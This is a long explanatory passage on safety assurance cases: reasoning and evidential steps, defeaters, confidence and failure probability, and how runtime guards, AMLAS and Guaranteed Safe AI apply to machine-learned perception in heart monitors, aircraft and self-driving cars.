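  - When a heart stops, the sound from the chest drops below the threshold within 2 seconds and stays there. (Evidence: measurements on patients.)
  - A nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds. (Evidence: 60 timed trials.)
- The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions. (Evidence: the proof, and a record of who reviewed it.)
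- The implementation meets the specification, given the assumptions.
  - The monitor that engineers tested behaves as specified. (Evidence: test results and static analysis.)
  - The monitors on the ward are the same as the one they tested. (Evidence: version records.)

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly separates the argument that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid from the argument that the system satisfies them. Real safety cases are far longer than this outline. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

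Rushby distinguishes two kinds of step in such an argument. A *reasoning step* supports a claim with other claims, as when the four claims support the top one. An *evidential step* supports a claim with evidence. He recommends rewriting any step that mixes the two, because reviewers have to judge the two kinds differently. They weigh the evidence for a claim and, once it is strong enough, treat the claim as settled. They then check the reasoning steps as they would a proof.

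The step from evidence to a claim can conceal some reasoning, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, advise writing one claim about "something measured" and another about "something useful". For the nurses, the measured claim is that in 60 trials a nurse always noticed the buzzer within 10 seconds. The useful claim is that nurses on this ward will notice it within 10 seconds. Writing both lets a reviewer see that the second goes further than the first, because 60 successes are compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent and the trials may not have resembled ordinary nights. The developers have to either weaken the useful claim, or run more trials and add a claim about the trial conditions.

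### Defeaters

Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. The idea of a defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock, and philosophers now distinguish three types. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim: last Tuesday a nurse took 40 seconds to notice the buzzer. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on whether the claim follows from its support: all the trials took place on weekdays. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the support itself: the person who ran the trials filled in the times from memory. Rushby doesn't find these distinctions very helpful, but a reviewer who has thought only of counterexamples could use them to look for other kinds of defeater.

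The developers investigate each defeater. If it is mistaken, they record why, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer. If it is correct, they change the argument, gather better evidence or change the monitor. Some real doubts cannot be removed or are not worth removing. For example, engineers may have good reasons to design a system to tolerate two faults, although a third could occur. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such a *residual doubt* to stand if somebody has assessed the risk, accepted it and recorded the decision.

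A correct defeater doesn't usually show that a claim is false. The nurses may still be quick even if the times in the trial records are unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby's software for building assurance cases therefore marks the claim, and everything that depends on it, as "unsupported".

A claim can also be true even though its support is bad. Rushby borrows an example from Bertrand Russell in which a woman sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Rushby wants the justification in an assurance case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have considered what could be wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the decision. To meet this standard, the woman would have had to check that the clock was running.

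### Should every reasoning step be deductive?

A step is *deductive* if the truth of its supporting claims guarantees the conclusion, and *inductive* if it only makes the conclusion likely. Rushby accepts inductive steps while people are still working on a case, but wants every reasoning step in the finished case to be deductive.

Hazards are the obvious difficulty, because a team that has found six and dealt with all six may have missed a seventh. Rushby's solution is to add the subclaim "these are all the hazards". It then follows that the team has dealt with every hazard, and anyone who doubts this has to examine the evidence for the subclaim: which method the team used, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked elsewhere.

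He demands this for two main reasons. First, nobody can keep a 500-page case in mind, so reviewers have to check it one step at a time, which they can do if each step is deductive. If a step has a gap, they must either believe that the gap is insignificant or hope that another part of the case deals with it. If the gap is insignificant, the authors could have called the step deductive. Second, an inductive step lacks some premise that would make it deductive. If the authors know anything about that premise, they should write it down. If they don't, they can't say how much doubt the gap causes.

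The opposing view is that arguments about real systems are unavoidably inductive. No hazard study can show that its list is complete, so adding a sentence that says it is complete makes the ward no safer. Rushby himself wrote in 2015 that an assurance case "cannot provide unequivocal proof" and described it as an inductive argument. Many early users of assurance cases drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied arguments in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree even on the premises. Rushby regrets this influence because he thinks Toulmin gave up the main advantage of logic, which is that people can check whether a conclusion follows without settling whether the premises are true.

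The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rushby concedes that, strictly speaking, every assurance case is inductive, since nobody is omniscient. His method moves all the uncertainty into the evidential steps, where people can weigh it. This helps a reviewer, who can ask for the evidence behind "these are all the hazards" but can't ask for the evidence behind a gap in the argument. However, she may treat the claim as settled because the layout requires her to accept or reject it. Few people who have worked with hazard studies would say that a list is literally complete. A weaker subclaim, such as "any hazard missing from this list will cause harm less than once in ten years", would be easier to believe, though the developers would then have to weaken the top claim to match. Bloomfield and Rushby's later work also permits inductive steps in exceptional cases.

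Rushby would let developers of less critical systems save effort by running fewer tests or accepting weaker evidence for a claim. The demand for deductive steps still rules out omitting a claim, because the conclusion would no longer follow from the claims that remained.

### Confirmation bias

Rushby says the main objection to assurance cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. He wants reviewers to counter it by proposing defeaters, and he wants the finished case to include these challenges and the answers to them.

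Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. If the monitor has already passed 500 tests, passing 20 more like them would surprise nobody and so adds little. A static analysis could still reveal something the tests missed, so a good result from it is worth more.

Both remedies depend on the people involved. A team can inflate its count of answered defeaters by inventing trivial ones. Reviewers who have to reconstruct an argument from hundreds of pages may comment only on its presentation. They also need enough independence and authority for their objections to lead to changes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the 737 MAX accidents do not refute their methods, because Boeing was not following established safety requirements and the FAA's oversight was weak. The NTSB was less critical, finding that FAA guidance permitted Boeing's assumptions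 about pilots. But on either account, the review process failed to catch a false assumption.

AI models could make thorough review less laborious. Yu and colleagues used four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to review assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing. The models found some real problems but also reported others that did not exist, and some of their comments were too general to help the developers. The researchers conclude that people still have to check and refine the reviews. Newer models may well do better.

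### Are four claims enough?

If all four claims are true, the monitor does what the ward wants, for the same reasons as with the lift. Contradictory assumptions can undermine the evidence by making a worthless proof look valid, but they don't affect this argument, because statements that are all true of the ward can't contradict one another.

Civil aviation has another list. In 2016 the FAA began work on a small set of "Overarching Properties", with the aim that a product shown to have all of them could be certified. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the three properties as they stood in 2019:

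| Property | What it requires | Nearest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended functions are correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The specification meets the requirements |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to those functions, under foreseeable operating conditions | The implementation meets the specification |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that those functions do not require has no unacceptable effect on safety | None directly |

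The two lists use the word "intent" differently. Rushby's claim about intent concerns the requirements, but the "intent" property in the Overarching Properties concerns whether a description of what the system will do matches the behaviour desired of it. Bloomfield and Rushby, in their work on AI systems, read these as the specification and the requirements respectively. They place the checking of requirements and assumptions about the environment earlier, outside the three properties. Evidence that a product has the "intent" property may therefore not show whether anybody asked the nurses what they wanted.

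Opinions differ somewhat on how useful the properties are. The white paper describes them as too abstract to use for certification until somebody refines them. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists the belief that they are too abstract to be practical as one of five misconceptions. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them in detail but says his explanation is not official guidance. The four claims are just as abstract, and developers have to refine them in the same way.

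Innocuity concerns whether something can be wrong with a system even if all four claims are true. Suppose the monitor's programmers install a library of ready-made code because they need its timer. The library also contains an unrequested program that broadcasts the monitor's readings by radio, so anyone in the car park can now pick up a patient's heartbeat. The buzzer still works as specified, and the specification doesn't mention radio.

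If the ward has a critical requirement that outsiders can't obtain patients' data, the broadcast violates it. If the other three claims were all true, every requirement would hold, so at least one of them must be false. Perhaps the specification should have forbidden all signals except those it lists, or the developers assumed that the library did only what they needed. If the ward has no such requirement but would want one, the requirements don't match its intent. All four claims can be true of a system with an unrequested function that does unacceptable harm only if the customer doesn't mind that kind of harm and no critical requirement forbids it. So innocuity adds nothing to the four claims when the critical requirements are complete.

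It may still be worth checking separately. Engineers usually start from the documents and look for the matching parts of the program, so they can easily overlook a part that matches nothing in them. To find it, they have to start from the program. One method is to derive tests from the requirements and record which parts of the program the tests exercise. If a part never runs, either the tests are incomplete or nobody asked for it. But this check wouldn't find every useless function. The alignment program that destroyed Ariane 5 had no purpose in flight, but the project had deliberately kept it, so it wasn't unrequested.

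### From confidence to the probability of failure

A hospital manager may ask how likely the monitor is to fail, and an argument that ends with "all four claims are true" doesn't answer her. Rushby connects confidence in the claims with the probability of failure as follows. A *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to act, here a patient's heart stopping. Since a fault is a violation of any of the four claims, a system can fail only if it has a fault and that fault causes a failure on the demand in question:

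pfd = pF|f × (1 − pnf)

Here pfd is the probability of failure on a demand, pnf is the probability that the system is not faulty, and pF|f is the probability that it fails on a demand if it is faulty. The value of pnf represents how confident people are in the four claims together.

Suppose the reviewers of the monitor have these (invented) degrees of confidence:

| Claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
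| 1. The requirements match the ward's intent | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2. The assumptions match the world | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3. The specification meets the requirements | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4. The implementation meets the specification | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, 0.11. So the probability that all four are true is at least 0.89, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.894. Bloomfield and Rushby describe both calculations and note that the results are close when the doubts are small. If the same misunderstandings tend to make several claims false together, the probability that all four are true could be higher, but not above 0.95, the confidence in the assumptions alone.

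Suppose a faulty monitor would fail on 1 demand in 100, so pF|f is 0.01. The probability of failure is then at most 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, or one failure in about 900 stopped hearts. If the developers proved beyond doubt that the implementation meets the specification, the total doubt would fall to 0.09 and the limit on the probability of failure to 0.0009. If they instead removed all doubt about the assumptions, the limit would fall to 0.0006, so a hospital with money for one more study should probably spend it on the nurses' response times.

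This comparison treats all faults as equally likely to cause a failure, which is unrealistic. Nurses who are out of earshot would miss the buzzer every night, while a timer that goes wrong after 50 days might never matter. The claim about requirements also causes difficulty, because if the ward forgot to ask for something, its absence violates no written requirement and so isn't a failure as defined here. Leaving that claim out would lower the limit from 0.0011 to 0.0010, but it seems better to keep it and count as failures any harms the ward would have forbidden if it had thought of them.

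The manager may also want to know how likely the monitor is to get through many demands without failing. For n demands, the probability is

psrv(n) = pnf + (1 − pnf) × (1 − pF|f)ⁿ

The first term covers the case where the monitor has no fault and so never fails. The second covers the case where it has a fault that causes no failure on any of the n demands. With the figures above, the probability of surviving 100 demands is about 0.93, and for 1,000 demands it is about 0.89. The monitor either has a fault or doesn't, and this doesn't change from one patient to the next, so it would be a mistake to treat each demand as an independent 0.0011 chance of failure. Doing so would give about 0.33 for 1,000 demands.

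However large n is, the probability of survival never falls below pnf. Rushby uses this to explain how anyone can justify certifying an airliner. US guidance says catastrophic failures should not be expected during the life of all aircraft of one type, which may mean a billion flights. If engineers are 90 per cent sure a type has no dangerous fault, they can be at least 90 per cent sure it will complete all those flights without a catastrophic failure. But if regulators approve ten types on this basis, they should expect one to have a dangerous fault. They therefore also need reasons to think that an aircraft with such a fault would rarely fail.

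The formula for a single demand also shows how confidence that a system has no faults can replace some testing. Early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that a protection system was faulty, and asked for tests showing that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. According to Rushby, if they had accepted 90 per cent confidence that it had no faults, tests showing less than one failure in 100 demands would have given the same result at much lower cost.

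### Which claims tests and experience bear on

Laboratory tests and experience on the ward can both raise confidence, but they bear on different claims:

| Claim | Laboratory tests of the monitor | Experience on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements match intent | Very little, since the tests take the requirements as given | Complaints and workarounds can reveal a mismatch; the failure log can't |
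| Assumptions match the world | Only assumptions about conditions that the laboratory reproduces | Directly, for the conditions that have occurred so far |
| Specification meets requirements | Nothing, if the tests check only the specification | Some, if the ward records whether each alert reached a nurse in time |
| Implementation meets specification | Directly | Some, though a late alert may have another cause |

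In the worked example, laboratory tests mainly address the doubt of 0.02 about the implementation. Even perfect tests would leave most of the total doubt of 0.11. A year of use on the ward gives evidence about more of the claims, but it can't easily separate them. If every alert reached a nurse in time, the specification may be right, or it may be wrong and the nurses unusually quick. This evidence also comes too late to protect the first patients.

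### Why testing alone can't show that an aircraft is safe

Testing could in principle make the four claims unnecessary. If engineers ran the whole system under realistic conditions for long enough and it didn't fail, they might not need to know why. This works for modest levels of risk but not for the much lower levels that aviation accepts.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours to guidance that no flight by any aircraft of a given type should end in such a failure. All the aircraft of a modern type may together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for as long again. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, they would therefore have to test it for about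 a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, the tests would still take more than a century.

Even for a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, the tests have to satisfy strict conditions. Engineers must choose them at random, with each situation as frequent as it will be in use. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the oracle must correctly classify every result as a pass or a failure. Future operation must also resemble the tests, so a counter that slowly fills up or a new kind of cyberattack could make the results worthless. These conditions are assumptions about the world, so somebody has to justify them in the same way as the other assumptions.

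Prior confidence in a system greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and it has run for 10,000 hours without failing. They don't know how often a remaining fault would cause a failure. A fault that caused failures very often would probably have shown up already, and one that caused them very rarely would be unlikely to matter soon, so the worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 40,000 hours. Even then, the system has about a 96 per cent chance of running for another 100,000 hours without failing. The statisticians Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed this worst-case reasoning, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *conservative Bayesian inference*.

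Nearly all of that 96 per cent comes from the 95 per cent the engineers started with. In the worst case, the 10,000 hours of testing reduced the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 hours only from 5 per cent to a little under 4. So the result depends mainly on the evidence for the four claims, and a team that overestimated its initial confidence would learn little about its mistake from the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say the initial confidence has to exceed 90 per cent for the method to be useful, so the monitor's 0.89 would fall just short.

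The calculation supports the practice of putting a new airliner into service gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that regulators might need confidence in only about 100,000 hours for the first year, for which 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, accepts gradual introduction if there is justified confidence at the start, but criticises developers who rely on tests and accumulating experience alone.

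Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the first passengers still face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the beginning and then falls. That defence depends on how well regulators have justified the initial estimate, which early passengers cannot check.

### How far to trust the numbers

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the pair made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that all 12 methods could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods combined measuring confidence with checking the argument's logic. They calculate confidence only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound, and think this avoids many of the problems. That is plausible,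 but when they wrote, they had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

If a case rests on 256 independent items of evidence, and reviewers are 99 per cent sure of each, the probability that all of them are right is less than 8 per cent. Yet airliners whose cases rest on far more evidence are very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the calculation leaves out how aircraft work. A flight control system reads its sensors many times a second, so it can correct a small error almost at once, and its backup units hide many other errors. The confidence figures used in the calculation are also unstable, since two experts may disagree widely about how sure to be of the same evidence.

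Evidence that supports a claim doesn't always support what follows from that claim. Suppose somebody draws a card and tells us that it is an ace. This supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, which would make it red, but it gives us no reason to think that the card is red. Rushby replies that an acceptable assurance case wouldn't contain such a step, because "ace of hearts" needs evidence for "hearts" as well as for "ace". For most purposes, he still prefers a simpler rule, under which reviewers accept the top claim if the evidence for every claim at the bottom of the argument is strong enough.

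The numbers are more useful for comparisons. The monitor's figures of 0.0011, 0.0009 and 0.0006 may all be wrong, but they are some evidence that more work on the assumptions would help more than more work on the program. A reviewer can change the figures and check whether that conclusion still holds. The assumptions would still be the largest source of doubt if she doubled the doubt about the implementation to 0.04, but not if she raised it to 0.06.

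The decision remains a person's judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that whoever evaluates a case should finish by writing down how she understands the system, what she thinks of the case and what she has decided. She might approve the heart monitor for the twelve beds closest to the nurses' station, accept the remaining doubt about loose microphones, and refuse to extend it to the far end of the corridor until somebody has repeated the trials there at night.

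## Applying the four claims to machine-learned components and general-purpose AI

A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in the pictures from a car's camera. Its developers collect many pictures in which somebody has marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the detector until its answers mostly agree with the marks. This is *machine learning*, and it suits tasks, such as recognising a person, that are hard to program with hand-written rules.

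The heart monitor's specification mentions only things that its computer can detect, such as 5 seconds of low sound. Nobody can write a complete specification of this kind for the pedestrian detector, because "pedestrian" names something in the world and the machine receives only pixels. One frame of high-definition video is a list of over 6 million numbers, and the specification would have to state which of these lists should make the detector report a pedestrian. "Report every pedestrian within 40 metres" is a requirement rather than a specification, because the machine can observe only what the camera delivers, not whether a person is there.

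The difficulty comes from perception more than from learning. Developers could train a program to set a valve from temperature and pressure readings, and still write down exactly what the valve should do for each pair. Tools can prove some properties of small learned programs, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, but not of programs as large as those that interpret camera images.

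### What the training data stand in for

Without a specification, developers have to rely on examples. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the data as an encoding of the component's specification. The four claims can be restated to fit:

| Claim | For the pedestrian detector | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves uncovered |
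|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements match intent | The labels mark everyone the car should avoid | Labelling rules, and comparisons between people who labelled the same pictures | Cases the rules don't mention, such as a person lying in the road |
| Assumptions match the world | The pictures represent the conditions the car will meet | Comparisons with records of weather, light and traffic | Rare events, and changes since somebody took the pictures |
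| Specification meets requirements | A detector this accurate on test pictures lets the car avoid people | Simulations and braking calculations | Errors that matter more than the average suggests |
| Implementation meets specification | The trained detector does as well on new pictures as on the test pictures | Tests on pictures kept out of training | Any reason to expect the same of pictures unlike those |

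Labelling involves many small decisions about what the customer wants, such as whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. A labeller may decide that in two seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training needs so many examples that developers often have another AI system label them. The detector may then learn that system's mistakes. If the test labels come from the same source, the tests will count those mistakes as correct.

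An accident in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates why accurate labels may not be enough. A self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, alternated between the two, and then classified her as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the tracking program never predicted her path correctly.

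The sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. To avoid her, the car needed to detect that something was moving into its path, and one consistent wrong label might have been more useful for this than a series of different ones. A test that counts correct labels picture by picture wouldn't measure whether the car could detect such movement. The specification (accurate labels) did not guarantee the requirement (don't hit people). Bloomfield and Rushby add that this car combined its sensors' results particularly badly. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

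The claim about unseen pictures is also hard to support. Researchers have changed pictures in ways that no person would notice but that cause a detector to give a completely different answer. Small stickers on a traffic sign can have the same effect. So a detector may respond very differently to a new picture that looks to us just like a test picture, and developers don't understand its workings well enough to predict when this will happen.

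Testing can still show that such errors are fairly rare. By the same arithmetic as for the nurses' response times, 3,000 pictures without a miss are good evidence of a miss rate below about 0.1 per cent, for pictures like those. But the car must be far more reliable than this. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a self-driving car should have at most one. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is at most one in about 33 million hours.

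### Surrounding the learned part with simpler components

In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should trust the learned part as little as possible. They recommend *guards*, components that check the system's behaviour while it runs and intervene when it becomes unsafe. A guard can have a complete specification even if the component it checks has none.

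One of their examples is a drone that AI controls and that is safe as long as it stays within a certain region. An ordinary navigation system checks its position, and ordinary guidance software turns it back if it gets too close to the edge. All four claims then concern familiar things:

- The requirement is that the drone stays in the region.
- The assumptions include limits on the wind and on the error in the measured position.
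- The specification states how close to the edge the drone may come before the guard takes over.
- The implementation is conventional software.

This requirement doesn't depend on any claim about the AI pilot. If the pilot is bad, the guard will intervene often and the drone may be useless, but it will stay in the region.

Sometimes developers can change the system's environment to make a guard possible. A driverless shuttle has to recognise pedestrians if it shares the road with them, but not if it runs on its own fenced track. This works only if the customer will accept a track, and a hospital that wanted to take patients from door to door may not.

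A guard for a car on an ordinary road might use radar to detect an obstacle ahead and apply the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers could provide strong assurance for this within a *micro-ODD*, a very narrow operational design domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. The narrow domain makes the assumptions easier to check but leaves out many accidents. One US study sorted collisions into 37 categories, and a guard that detects only obstacles ahead doesn't protect against a car coming from the side. The guard may also brake hard for a harmless object and cause a rear-end collision.

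Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for its own micro-ODD, with a selector that switches between them. City traffic might need a short-range radar, while a highway might need a longer-range camera and gentler changes of speed. The selector needs its own evidence, because a sound guard doesn't help if the selector has chosen a different one. They expect recognising the domain to be simple enough that strong evidence is possible, though the selector may itself use machine learning.

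Another way to make a crude guard tolerable is to reduce how often it has to act. Suppose the car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard can't identify the object and will brake hard at the last moment. A separate AI safety system could detect the object earlier and change lanes as a precaution. The developers only have to show that this middle layer makes emergency braking rare, which is a much weaker claim than that it keeps the car safe, and one that testing can support.

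### How much a second channel can reduce the risk

If a main system and its guard each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. They usually aren't, because some demands are difficult for both. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is difficult, and each system fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on none of the others. Each system then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. But even if their failures on difficult demands are independent of each other, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than one in a million.

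Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying is justified. One system, A, is complex and will fail occasionally. The other, B, is so simple that it may be *perfect*, which means that it will never fail however long it runs. Either of them can make the whole system safe. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is then

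pfd ≤ pA × pB

where pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. pB is the probability that B is not perfect, which is different from the probability that B fails on a demand. An informal version of the argument goes like this:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so this can happen only if B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
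4. If we already know how often A fails, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

Step 4 would not work if it concerned B's failures rather than B's imperfection, because a demand on which B fails is probably difficult, so A is more likely to fail on it too. B's imperfection is a property of its design, so knowing that B is imperfect gives no information about which demand comes next.

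The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England prompted this work. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors had thought there was a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) that the secondary system was imperfect, the bound for the two systems together would have been 1 failure in 100,000 demands.

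There must be a safe state that either system can bring about. A reactor can shut down, but a car in the fast lane has no equally safe option. The mechanism that connects the two systems must also be very simple, because its faults could disable both. The bound covers only failures to act, so the losses from unnecessary shutdowns or emergency braking have to be calculated separately. Littlewood and Rushby also leave out failures caused by worn or broken hardware, which others would have to add.

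"Perfect" means free of critical failures, so a guard can be imperfect because its developers misjudged which failures are critical. Suppose they prove that it always brakes for obstacles ahead but forget about obstacles that approach from the side. The guard meets its specification but is still imperfect. Estimating pB therefore involves doubts about the requirements, the assumptions and the specification as well as the program.

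Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and their uncertainty about the two may be linked. Suppose they think the developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.01. If careless, pA is 0.01 and pB is 0.2. Multiplying the average pA by the average pB gives a bound of about 0.0005. The correct method is to multiply pA by pB in each case and then average the products, which gives about 0.001, almost twice as much. Littlewood and Rushby show how to get a cautious figure from three estimates under plausible assumptions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a second system that is only "quasi-perfect", which may be easier for a regulator to believe.

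### When the guard also has to recognise people

The bound is of little use if the guard needs machine learning to recognise pedestrians. Nobody could plausibly claim that such a guard will never fail, so pB is close to 1 and the bound is close to pA. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but the bound reflects almost none of that benefit.

Some guards have no perception of their own and check the car's planned actions against the main system's picture of the surroundings. This can catch a bad plan, but if the main system has missed a pedestrian, the guard will miss her too and approve a plan that would hit her.

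Giving the guard its own cameras and its own trained detector is better, but some scenes are hard for any detector. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise self-driving taxi, and the taxi then dragged the pedestrian along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set had included such a case. The training sets for two detectors could easily both lack it, even if they contained different pictures. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend using different detectors, because combinations are generally more reliable than one detector alone, but they describe the resulting assurance as weak.

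In self-driving cars, therefore, a guard that doesn't recognise people can have strong assurance, but it covers few hazards and may brake too often. If it does recognise people, it covers more hazards but again depends on perception that nobody yet knows how to assure. Until somebody finds a way, a strong case is likely to be available only for systems whose dangerous actions a simple guard can detect.

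### Seeking assurance of the learned part itself

Others try to justify confidence in the learned component directly. The best-developed method is AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. A team at the University of York published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case:

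1. *Scope.* Describe the component, the system around it and the operating environment, and identify which safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. *Requirements.* Translate these into measurable requirements for machine learning, covering both performance and robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions vary).
3. *Data.* State what the data must be like, then collect and check them. They should be relevant to the operating environment, accurate, balanced and complete.
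4. *Learning.* Train the model and justify the choices made in doing so.
5. *Verification.* Test the model on data that it did not meet in training.
6. *Deployment.* Check that the component still meets its safety requirements inside the whole system.

Developers may have to return to an earlier stage when they find a problem. For example, if the model does badly in fog, they may need to change the robustness requirement and collect more foggy pictures.

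Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that detects stop signs. They derive three requirements from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and other facts, such as the car's speed and braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign on the car's route in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The probability that it reports a sign that isn't there must be below 1 per cent in each frame. And it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

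The first of these does not guarantee what the team started from. A detector that sees nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame and never sees the other could meet the 95 per cent limit, yet the car would drive past one sign in twenty. This could happen if a branch hides part of that sign in every frame. A further requirement, such as a minimum number of detections for each sign, could fix this. The limit on false detections also relies on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second it would allow up to 18 false detections a minute, so the program that decides when to brake must not act on a detection in a single frame.

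In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with one measure, *mean average precision*, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The score must be at least 0.90. They recognise that somebody has to show that this score ensures all three requirements. This is the claim about the specification again, and it needs care because strong results on one part of a combined score can offset weak results on another.

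The robustness requirement is that the score stays at 0.90 across listed amounts of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obscuration and damage to the sign. With three or four settings for each, there are 1,728 combinations. The list makes the assumptions about operating conditions much easier to check than a phrase like "normal weather". It doesn't include snow on the sign, unless that counts as obscuration. Experts have to justify leaving anything out.

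Of the four claims, AMLAS covers the one about intent least. It starts from safety requirements that other engineers have derived, and records the assumption that they did so correctly. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and was not designed mainly for large language models. Its developers report applications in health care, the car industry and aerospace. These reports are some evidence that engineers can use it, but they do not measure how many accidents it prevents.

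Two standards for road vehicles cover related work. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Developers look for these hazards with large numbers of simulations and trials. Critics want them to use formal methods too, because even a large set of trials leaves cases out. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, from safety requirements and data through testing to monitoring in use.

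UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the case includes the claim that a car stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the claim or the design is probably wrong, and the developers may discover this before anybody gets hurt.

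Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this kind of work as good practice but don't think it provides adequate assurance of perception. They object that robustness is not quite what matters, since a detector's answer can be stable but wrong. Their main reason is that nobody understands a large trained model well enough to say why it will work on new inputs. AMLAS makes this doubt easier to locate, because each claim has its own evidence, but does not remove it. Developers could combine the two responses by using AMLAS for a car's main detector and a simple guard for emergencies. They would then mainly have to decide how much of the safety case should rest on each.

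### Stating the claims formally: Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which would use mathematics to set a limit on the risk from an AI system. It has three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system will satisfy the safety specification if the world model is right.

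These correspond closely to parts of the reference model. The world model contains the assumptions. The "safety specification" is a requirement in Jackson's sense, because it concerns effects on the world. The verifier is meant to establish formula 1, which states directly that the assumptions and the program together imply the requirements. If this worked, developers would not need a separate specification written in terms of pixels.

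The argument for trying Guaranteed Safe AI is that the usual evidence of safety is weak. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examined companies' and governments' frameworks for AI safety and found mainly "red teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and adjustments to the model itself. They treat Guaranteed Safe AI as an exception because it at least requires a model of the world, explicit safety requirements and a proof. ARIA, a British government research agency, is developing the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

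But Bloomfield and Rushby count eight steps in engineering a critical system and find only three of them in the proposal. They consider three of the missing steps the hardest and most likely to go wrong: analysing hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with those hazards, and making the overall assurance case. The proposal's supporters might reply that some of these steps are implicit in it. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless call such proposals speculative.

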